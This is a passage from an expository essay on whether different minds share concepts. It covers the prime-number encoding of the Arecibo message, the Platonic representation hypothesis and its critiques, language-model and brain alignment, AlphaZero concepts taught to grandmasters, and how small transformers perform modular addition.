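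It is also unclear how much the history of the polyhedron applies to numbers. A post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *vagueness in mathematics?*, uses Lakatos's examples against Waismann but concedes that it is hard to imagine a borderline case of an even natural number. Whyte therefore needs evidence about primes in particular.

### Whether 1 is prime

Euclid defined a prime as a number that only a unit measures (in modern terms, divides). Caldwell and Xiong (2012), in *What is the Smallest Prime?*, explain that Euclid and most of his contemporaries did not consider 1 a number, so they had no reason to ask whether it was prime. Some later writers counted only odd numbers as primes and started with 3. After Simon Stevin published his decimal notation in 1585, mathematicians gradually came to treat 1 as a number, and then disagreed for more than three centuries about whether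 it was prime.

Christian Goldbach treated 1 as a prime in a letter to Euler in 1742, but Euler left it out of his list of primes. The number theorist V. A. Lebesgue excluded it in 1856, included it in 1859 and excluded it again in 1864. G. H. Hardy's textbook began the primes with 1 in its 1933 edition and with 2 in its 1938 edition. Caldwell and Xiong found no period in which most mathematicians defined 1 as prime, so the popular claim that it "used to be prime" is too simple.

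The usual reason for excluding 1 from the primes is the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 or 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. Whyte concludes that mathematicians excluded 1 because they wanted an elegant theorem, not because the concept of a prime required it.

Caldwell and Xiong agree that this is a matter of definition, and show that adding two characters, "1 <", would repair the theorem if 1 were prime. But they add that mathematicians do not choose definitions at random. The main difficulty with 1 appeared when mathematicians studied wider number systems, such as the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + b*i*, where a and b are whole numbers and *i* squared is −1. In this system 5 equals both (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and (1 + 2*i*)(1 − 2*i*), but each factor in one product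 is a factor in the other multiplied by *i* or −*i*. To say that 5 has only one factorisation, mathematicians have to ignore multiplication by 1, −1, *i* and −*i*, which they call units. They therefore class 1 as a unit, not a prime.

Another civilisation that studied these numbers would have the same reason to treat 1 separately, whatever it had decided before. So the history of 1 supports Whyte's claim that the concept of a prime was once open, but it also suggests that later discoveries can lead different civilisations towards the same decision. Disagreement about whether 1 is prime also does little harm to communication. Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* starts the primes with 1 and the film starts them with 2, but probably few people in either audience had trouble recognising them.

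### Two planets with other primes

Whyte accepts that the status of 1 makes no difference to the Arecibo message. She uses the case of 1 to show that the concept could have developed differently in ways that do matter. Her two examples are about people just like us, with ten fingers and radio telescopes, on planets where mathematics has had a different history.

On Twin-Prime Earth, ancient mathematicians cared more about numbers than about geometry. They noticed pairs like 11 and 13, or 17 and 19, before they had a general concept of a prime, and proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. (Whyte assumes for the story that this is true.) Later they discovered numbers like 23, which have no factors except 1 and themselves, but no partner two away. They voted not to call these numbers prime, and only a few specialists kept studying them. The length of the message, 1679, is 23 times 73.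 On their definition 73 is prime, because it has the partner 71, but 23 is not, so their astronomers might see nothing special about the length.

The inhabitants of the World of Pure Imagination made the opposite choice. They love abstraction, and they use the word "prime" for everything that mathematicians on Earth call Gaussian primes, Eisenstein primes, prime ideals and so on. They know that 23 and 73 are factors of 1679, but they see so many patterns of this kind that one more seems trivial. Whyte compares noticing this factorization to noticing that "carthorse" is an anagram of "orchestra".

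On the philosopher Joost Jacob Vecht's stricter account of open texture, the modern definition of a prime is closed. Whyte replies that the concept only needs to have been open in the past, because another civilisation could have closed it differently. A sender might also object that we can only hope to reach species that have our concept of a prime, just as we can only hope to reach those with radio. She answers that this gives up part of the purpose of sending messages, and that we should design messages for a wider audience if we can. She claims only that her two histories are possible, not that they are likely.

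That shows the semiprime design could fail on these planets, but not that it is likely to. An astronomer can find the layout of the Arecibo message without any concept of a prime. She can write the 1679 digits in rows of equal length and check whether the last row is full. Rows of 22 leave 7 digits over, and rows of 24 leave 23. She needs to try only the lengths from 2 to 40, because 41 × 41 is 1681, so any rectangle must have at least one side of 40 or less. Of these lengths, only 23 leaves nothing over, and swapping the sides gives rows of 73.

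This works equally well on Twin-Prime Earth, because 23 divides 1679 whether or not anyone calls 23 prime. It also works in the World of Pure Imagination. There, 73 splits further into (8 + 3*i*)(8 − 3*i*), but a row length is a count of digits, so only ordinary whole numbers are relevant.

Whyte grants that the people of Twin-Prime Earth could factor 1679, but worries that they would have no reason to try, since there are endless ways to analyse a signal and it may only be noise. This is a fair concern about a number meant to catch someone's attention. But a signal that switches neatly between two frequencies for nearly three minutes would probably attract attention anyway, and 39 divisions are very little work for anyone with a computer. Zenil's search for the row length with the lowest complexity does not depend on factors. All these methods still require the idea of laying out a signal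 in rows to make a picture, which is a human convention unrelated to primes, and people with a different history might well lack it.

The sender can also remove the problem. Whyte notes that the designers of the Cosmic Call chose their page size largely for aesthetic reasons, and included synchronisation marks that readers could use instead. A pause after every 23 digits would do the same for the Arecibo message. A message that uses primes as a sign of intelligence, as Beacon in the Galaxy does, can include a list of them. An astronomer on Twin-Prime Earth who received 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 would see that 2 and 23 are not prime by her definition, but also that no number on the list has a smaller factor other than 1. Whyte's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single number to convey a message's layout, but a much weaker reason to doubt that we share arithmetic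 with its readers.

### Mathematics from bodies and from history

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez trace the differences between possible systems of mathematics to the body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people build mathematics out of a small inborn sense of number and a series of metaphors. Children learn to think of numbers as collections of objects, so adding means putting two collections together. They also learn to think of numbers as places along a path, so adding means walking further. Negative numbers make little sense as collections, but on the path they are places on the other side of the starting point.

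Lakoff and Núñez trace more advanced ideas to further metaphors of this kind. Multiplying by −1 moves a point on the path half a turn around the start. Multiplying by *i* twice is the same as multiplying by −1, so multiplying by *i* once can be understood as a quarter turn. They argue that the idea of infinity comes from imagining that an endless process has a final result, as when someone treats the endless decimal 0.999... as a finished number and finds that it equals 1. They conclude that people can know only human mathematics, and that science cannot show whether any other kind exists.

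If this view is right, message designers should be careful about which metaphors they rely on. Vakoch (2015), in *Communicating with the other*, worries that Lincos introduces ideas about infinity so early that a reader who misunderstands them may be unable to follow the rest of the course. He suggests basing descriptions of human behaviour on three-dimensional space and motion. That would suit any creature that moves around, though it still assumes something about the reader's body.

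But the origin of an idea does not determine what other minds can do with it. The metaphors of collecting objects and moving along a path both give 2 + 3 = 5, which is some evidence that arithmetic depends on neither. Creatures without limbs might get the same sums from pulses of light or their own heartbeats. Lakoff and Núñez can reply that both metaphors come from human bodies, and that people keep only the metaphors that agree. Their evidence comes from humans, so it cannot show how differently creatures with other kinds of bodies would calculate.

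The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined a more extreme case, a vast, solitary jellyfish with human intelligence living deep in the Pacific. It would feel motion, temperature and pressure but never meet separate objects, so Atiyah thought it would have nothing to count. It might develop a mathematics of smooth change without whole numbers. Minsky's argument from limited resources suggests that even the jellyfish would benefit from dividing its experience into things, but a creature that never has to find food or avoid enemies may get by without doing so, and it would have no reason to build a radio telescope.

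In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016), Wolfram says that there is a vast universe of possible computations, and that which ones a civilisation has explored depends very much on the details of its history. His example is binary numbers, which now look like one of the most basic ideas in mathematics. The ancient Chinese *I Ching* uses something like them, but hardly anyone cared about them until computers made them useful. Wolfram thinks that François Viète, who helped to invent modern algebra in the sixteenth century, would probably not have known what to make of them.

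This is a good reason not to assume that extraterrestrials will recognise our favourite results, or that a long list of theorems will mean anything to them. It matters less for elementary arithmetic. Differences in what two civilisations have explored are a problem for conversation only if neither can learn from the other. Viète may never have thought about binary numbers, but someone could have taught him to read them in an afternoon, because they are only another way of writing numbers he already knew. The Arecibo message and Lincos both use binary, and both begin by showing the reader how it works.

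### Different concepts of one structure

Viète's case suggests that, in general, two parties with different concepts can still have mathematics in common. *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, describes two children who learn about sets before they learn to count. One learns that each number is the set of all smaller numbers, and the other that each number is the set containing only the number just before it. The first child says that 3 is a member of 5, and the second disagrees, because for him the only member of 5 is 4. But they agree on every calculation, including that 23 × 73 is 1679.

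Structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics conclude that arithmetic is about the pattern the two versions share, whatever the numbers are made of. Dedekind's theorem supports them, since any two systems that meet his three conditions differ only in the names of their numbers. Platonists can similarly say that two concepts refer to the same mathematical object, just as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus.

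Gibbons (2021), in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, asks why people can't agree on the definition of something as universal as a prime number if mathematics is a Platonic realm independent of them. A Platonist can answer that they disagreed about which numbers the word should cover. Goldbach and Euler, for example, treated 1 differently but agreed on which numbers divide which. Similarly, we could talk to the people of Whyte's two planets with a short dictionary. On Twin-Prime Earth, our "prime" would translate as "prime, or without factors and without a partner", though the number 2 would need some care because it is only one away from 3. In the World of Pure Imagination, it would translate as "prime among the whole numbers".

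The structuralist reply has limits. Two parties can compare their concepts of a structure only if both have found it, and neither structuralism nor Platonism implies that everyone will. The reply is also easier to apply to the counting numbers, which Dedekind's conditions fully specify, than to a concept like the polyhedron while people are still arguing about its definition. Two civilisations could have theorems about "polyhedra" that seem incompatible, and need a long exchange to discover that they were talking about different solids.

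The arguments of de Bruin and of Lakoff and Núñez are more serious objections to mathematics as common ground than Whyte's fables are. Her two civilisations have the same whole numbers as we do but sort them differently, so a sender can help them by adding a pause or a list. Changing the encoding would not be enough for a mind that has never had a reason to count, like the jellyfish Atiyah imagined, because someone would first have to teach it what a number is.

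## Whether neural networks and people form the same concepts

Researchers can compare the representations inside two neural networks, which are lists of numbers. If networks trained on different material develop similar representations, that is some evidence that features of the world lead learners to them. If human brains have similar representations too, people and machines may have more in common than their matching answers show.

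### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they are trained on different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner might work back from either set to the objects. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the project began in early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, when researchers knew that larger networks with more data did better at many tasks but did not know why.

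Some earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image-recognition network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. The combined network still worked well, although one half had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Luca Moschella and colleagues later joined the first part of a network trained in one language, such as English, to the last part of a network trained in another, such as French. This combination worked well without a trained layer between the two parts.

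Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Each new task rules some out, much as each observation of the lamp with three switches halved the number of behaviours that fitted.
- A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best one.
- Networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so.

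The first reason applies to any learner that has to do many things, including an animal, but the representations that work for all those tasks may still differ from one another. The third reason depends on a shared inductive bias. Networks are all made of similar parts, so they may share a standard of simplicity that a brain or an extraterrestrial does not have.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for a simplified world. The proof uses a number called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance:

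PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

Suppose that rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 4 per cent, their PMI is the logarithm of 4. The proof concerns networks that learn to distinguish pairs of things that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, such a network can represent things so that the similarity between any two equals their PMI, apart from a constant.

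If every event had exactly one picture and one description, counting pictures would give the same PMI as counting descriptions, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions would end up with the same table of similarities. In the real world, thousands of different pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no picture fully conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues say their proof holds strictly only when each kind of data contains all the information about the world, and that networks with different information cannot converge completely.

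### Counting shared neighbours

It is hard to compare two networks directly, because the fifth number in one network's list need not have anything to do with the fifth number in another's. The lists may even have different lengths. Huh and colleagues therefore looked at which items each network places close together. Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, works as follows for a vision model and a language model:

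1. Take *n* photographs with captions. Give the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model.
2. For each photograph, find the *k* other photographs with the closest representations. For its caption, find the *k* closest other captions.
3. Count how many items are on both lists, and divide by *k*.
4. Average the result over all *n* items.

A score of 1 means that the two models have the same neighbours everywhere, and 0 means that they have none in common.

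Two unrelated models would still share some neighbours by chance. Each item has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, and the vision model lists *k* of them. If the language model's list of *k* neighbours is unrelated, each neighbour on it has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being on the vision model's list. The score is the fraction of neighbours the lists share, so its average by chance is also *k*/(*n* − 1). With 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, this is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

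Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours among 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, which gives almost the same chance level. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of real differences.

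Part of the gap probably comes from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. In another test, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths. The longer captions gave higher scores, which fits this explanation.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks tended to have similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's were also better at mathematical word problems. But stronger models tend to be better at everything, so this does not show that shared representations help with mathematics.

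### Similarity that comes from size

A score can also rise with the size of the networks, even if their representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways this happens.

The first involves width, the number of values in each representation, which affects global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of items. If two networks each describe *n* items with *d* numbers, there are *d* × *d* ways to pair a number from one with a number from the other. Some of these pairs will correlate by chance, and CKA adds up these chance correlations. For completely random numbers, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is close to zero when *n* is much larger than *d* but one half when they are equal. Real networks are less random than this, but wider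 ones still get higher scores even when their representations are no more alike.

Mutual nearest neighbours has much less trouble with width, because its chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) does not contain *d* at all.

Depth, the number of layers, affects both kinds of measure. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the highest of 1,600 will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

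Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They match each photograph with the caption of some other photograph, use the same shuffled order for every layer, and again record the highest score. This keeps the width and depth of the networks but destroys any real connection between their inputs. After many shuffles, they choose a threshold *t* that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is *s* and the maximum possible score is 1, the corrected score is

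(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

or zero if *s* is below *t*. With a real score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, for example, the corrected score would be about 0.14.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs of models and the same number of captioned images. The table shows the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each kind of score and the language models' ability.

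| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the two sets of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After correction, the trend in global similarity largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. The corrected scores also showed no agreement between networks about exactly how far apart neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall shape would also have the same neighbours. They found the same pattern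 when they compared language models with models trained on video.

### What the networks have in common

Gröger's results suggest that two good networks tend to represent the same things as close neighbours, but leave some doubt about whether the overall arrangement also matches.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that models converge globally as well as locally, to some extent. They point out that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on the strength of each similarity. To separate the two, they found the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each model, then counted the links that two models shared. For 1,000 items, this set has 999 links, and two unrelated models would share about two of them. After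 the same correction for chance, the proportion of shared links still generally increased with the models' ability.

Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match, but their three settings for this requirement become very strict. On the most tolerant, a shared link gets half weight if it is twice as long in one model as in the other, once both models' distances are on the same scale. On the middle setting, a difference of only 1 per cent reduces the link's weight to about 37 per cent. A low score on that setting rules out nearly identical distances, but the distances could still be roughly similar.

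Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why neighbours match better than distances in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suppose that a network represents each thing approximately as a sum of its attributes. A cherry and a strawberry might each be "red" plus "fruit", a banana "yellow" plus "fruit", and a fire engine "red" plus "vehicle". In any network that works like this, the strawberry will be the cherry's nearest neighbour. Whether the banana or the fire engine comes next depends on how much weight the network gives to colour. Two networks can therefore have the same attributes and the same closest neighbours but different distances.

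To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained a second kind of network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each representation into a few attributes from a large list. These attributes often matched better between vision and language models than the original representations did. Such matches come closer to showing shared concepts than lists of neighbours do, because a network could place cherries near strawberries without having anything like a concept of fruit. But the attributes depend partly on how the autoencoder works, and people still have to decide what each one means.

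Both kinds of test use fixed pictures and texts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, instead studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, such as pushing a block or pulling a rope. In each system, a fixed vision network turned images into numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learned to predict the next set of numbers. The systems used different vision networks but the same predictor design.

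Li and colleagues used the predictor from the best-performing system as a reference and tracked how many neighbours the others shared with it. Two predictors whose vision networks had learned in very different ways became more similar to the reference during training. The similarity scores usually fell at first and then often rose again, so the predictors had not simply inherited this similarity from their vision networks. The researchers could also join parts of several predictors with only a limited loss in performance.

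One predictor did not converge. Its vision network was a ResNet, an older design that processes an image in small overlapping patches, whereas the others were transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. The ResNet system was much worse at most tasks, which might explain why it did not converge. But in one maze it reached the goal in 76 per cent of attempts, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for three systems whose representations were much closer to the reference. At least in a simple maze, systems can perform about equally well with quite different representations.

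### What a representation is about

Even a perfect match between two networks' representations would not show what those representations are about. Suppose that wolves in a collection of photographs nearly always stand in snow. Two networks might both place all the wolf pictures close together because of the snow, and their representations would then match even though neither was about wolves.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this question with a problem Fodor raised about minds. If a horse on a dark night causes the same state in someone's brain as a dog does, we would like to say that the state represents dogs and the person has made a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse on a dark night", and the person was right. Similarity measures compare patterns of causes and responses, so they cannot settle what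 the states represent or when a network is wrong.

One answer is that what an internal state represents depends on what the system uses it for. A frog's brain may respond to any small dark moving thing, but the response is useful because it helps the frog catch flies. Landau and Keren suggest that researchers find out what later parts of a network do with a representation, and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. They accept that alignment may show that networks organise information in similar ways, but deny that this alone shows that the networks represent one underlying reality.

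*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related objection. It accepts that representations of different kinds of data have similar structures, but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues model reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation that others could converge on. They could reply that networks converge on a representation of the distribution, as networks do in the proof about PMI. But that proof assumes that pictures and descriptions come from the same events. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that most recent methods for aligning representations make a similar assumption, so their success with a particular pair of networks does not test it independently.

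This objection matters less for communication than for metaphysics. Two people can agree about which animals are wolves without a theory of what their brain states represent. They do need a way to notice when one of them has been responding to the snow rather than the animal, for instance by looking at a wolf in a forest without snow.

### Language models and human brains

The comparisons so far have been between networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with human brains. All of them use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through the changes in blood flow that follow a few seconds later.

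In a typical study, people lie in a scanner and listen to stories or read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers give the same words to a language model and record its representations. They fit a formula that predicts activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the numbers in those representations. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's "brain score". Of the 25 studies, 22 use this approach.

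Several studies found that larger models have higher brain scores. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in a model's size raises the score by about the same amount. However, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child experiences, scored almost as well as models trained on billions. Better predictions of the next word did not raise the score further.

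The method has the same problem with width as CKA. A larger model usually gives the formula more numbers to combine, and a formula with enough numbers can fit many things. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. An untrained model has random weights, so its success can't come from learned concepts. Once they accounted for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

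When Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for how well models predicted the next word, the models still matched activity in the brain's language areas. In one comparison of 25 models, training on a wide range of instructions improved the match with brain activity by an average of 6 per cent, but another study that compared models of the same size found no significant benefit.

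López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, though they say that neither a model's size nor its skill at prediction fully explains the match between models and brains. The evidence for some match is fairly good, but the evidence that the two converge as models grow is much weaker because of the problem with width. A high brain score shows only that someone can predict part of the brain's activity from the model, and the brain might still organise the same information very differently.

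### Shared data or a shared world

Another possible reason the networks resemble one another, and us, is that they copied our way of dividing up the world, since most of them learned from things people made. If so, an extraterrestrial that learned from the same world but not from us might have quite different representations.

Separate training sets do not remove this problem. A vision model and a language model may have no training files in common, but people took the photographs and wrote the sentences. People photograph birthday cakes and sunsets much more often than the undersides of tables, and they favour the same subjects when they write. Some vision models also learned from labels, which contain human categories. In tests by Huh and colleagues, the vision models most similar to language models were those trained on pictures with their captions. They became less similar after further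 training on a different task.

The comparison of 78 vision models has a similar weakness. Forty-nine of them had the same design and training method, and differed only in the images they learned from. Some of the 78 learned from artificial images instead of photographs. The stronger models may therefore have had similar representations partly because they learned from similar images.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They attribute this to models forming more accurate representations of words they have seen more often. As expected, the error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has about half the error. The result fits the idea that models converge as they get more data, but they could as easily be converging on English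 usage as on facts about the world, since they should also agree about unicorns if people write about them often enough.

The best evidence that the world plays a part in shaping these concepts comes from colour. Huh and colleagues used language models to measure how similar 20 colour words are. They also counted how often different colours appear in nearby pixels in photographs, without using any words. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, with orange between red and yellow, and it resembled the way people perceive them.

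Even pixels reflect human vision. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. A honeybee sees ultraviolet and has trouble with red, so a camera built for bees would record different colours and might well produce a different arrangement. The experiment supports the claim that two learners with the same senses can reach similar representations by different routes. This is encouraging for common ground between people and AI systems, since those systems mostly use human text and cameras designed for human eyes, but it is much weaker evidence about minds with other senses.

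Huh and colleagues mention that researchers' choices might also partly explain the convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and they keep the designs that run well on existing computers. A more direct test of the world's influence would compare networks trained on human pictures and text with networks trained on data from something like sonar, or from cameras carried by animals. If the two kinds of network also converged, shared human data could not be the whole explanation.

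### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a partial test of this kind. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. People invented chess, but they did not teach AlphaZero how to play it well. If it has concepts that people lack, we can ask whether people can learn them.

Some evidence suggests that chess programs go beyond human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could tell from its early layers, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, whether a human concept, such as control of the centre, applied to a position. The accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. Those layers may contain concepts that people don't use, though they may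 also keep the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. They searched its representations for patterns that separated the lines of play it selected from worse ones it had examined. They kept only the patterns that were both teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero played better on new positions after learning from examples of it, and new if AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did.

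Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. Next they studied positions along with the moves AlphaZero would play. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
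| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the study was small. The first three had 12 puzzles per stage, and the fourth had 16 and solved only one more in the final stage than in the first. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterward. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier puzzles may explain part of the gain. The study appeared in a scientific journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

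If the improvement is real, people learned something from a system that had never seen a human game, and they learned it from examples, without any definition of the concepts. That would be evidence against the most pessimistic view of minds with different histories. But the people already shared a great deal with AlphaZero, including the board, the rules and the aim of winning. The researchers had also selected concepts that at least one other learner could pick up, so AlphaZero may have other concepts that nobody can teach.

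The grandmasters may also have found the right moves for different reasons than AlphaZero. A person and a program can agree on a dozen puzzles and disagree on the next, like the two systems that both continued 1, 2, 4, 8 with 16. Testing more puzzles would reveal some of these differences, especially if researchers chose positions where the human explanation and AlphaZero's representation led to different moves.

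## Whether neural networks do arithmetic the way people do

It is easier to check whether a person and a program reach an answer the same way in addition than in chess. Researchers have worked out much of how several networks add and can compare it with how people add.

### Adding on a clock face

Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because a twelve-hour clock starts again after twelve. Mathematicians call this modular addition. You add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number (here 12) and keep the remainder.

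Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. On this clock 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of these right, but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

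By then the network had arranged the numbers around five circles, on which it added by combining angles. On one circle, each number is about 44.6 degrees further round than the number before it, so that counting through all 113 numbers takes exactly 14 turns. The sum 70 + 60 works like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Leaving out complete turns, 70 is at 242.1 degrees and 60 is at 156.1 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on the circle. These are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60.
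2. Combine the two angles, A and B, with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.786 and 0.619, the position of a point at 38.2 degrees.
3. Compare this point with every possible answer. An answer at angle C scores cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if the angles match and less if they do not. The number 17 is at 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1.
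4. Do the same on the other four circles, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The other circles matter because numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. The table compares 17 and 25, which are only about 3 degrees apart on the first circle. The table weights all five circles equally, roughly as the network does.

| Turns needed to count through all 113 numbers | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
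|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from its calculations, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed everything that repeated at other rates, it improved slightly. They also saw the circles forming gradually, well before the network got better at new sums. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

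The network learned to use circles without any human text to copy, though people had given it a task that was already circular. Its procedure is unlike the one most people would use. A person would probably add 70 and 60 to get 130, then subtract 113. The network gets the answer without using a symbol for 130.

### The clock and the pizza

Another network may solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a clock with 59 numbers and varied their attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each item in the input receives. Networks with ordinary attention used the procedure that Nanda had described, which the paper calls the clock. Networks with fixed attention cannot easily multiply one number's cosine by the other's, as the identities require, and they averaged the two points instead.

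A twelve-hour clock shows why this works. The points halfway between 2 and 4 and halfway between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every other answer has its own line through the centre. These lines divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the procedure the pizza.

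The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can get around this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent. A clock network with three circles got them all right. Some of their other networks did not arrange the numbers in circles.

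Two networks can therefore learn the same sums by different procedures. A clock with 59 numbers allows only 3,481 sums, and someone could check both networks' answers to all of them without noticing that the procedures differ.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle narrows down the answer in a similar way, but less precisely. In the worked sum, the first circle leaves 9, 17 and 25 almost tied, and the second rules out 9 and 25. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of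 several designs, with one to four layers. As their theory predicted, the number of circles grew only logarithmically with the size of the clock.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They found the same disc of averaged points in the supposed clock network as in the pizza network. They concluded that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

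If they are right, the two kinds of network differ much less than their names suggest. But largely the same team wrote both papers, and Zhong's two networks did behave differently. When each had only one circle left, the pizza network failed completely for some distances between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

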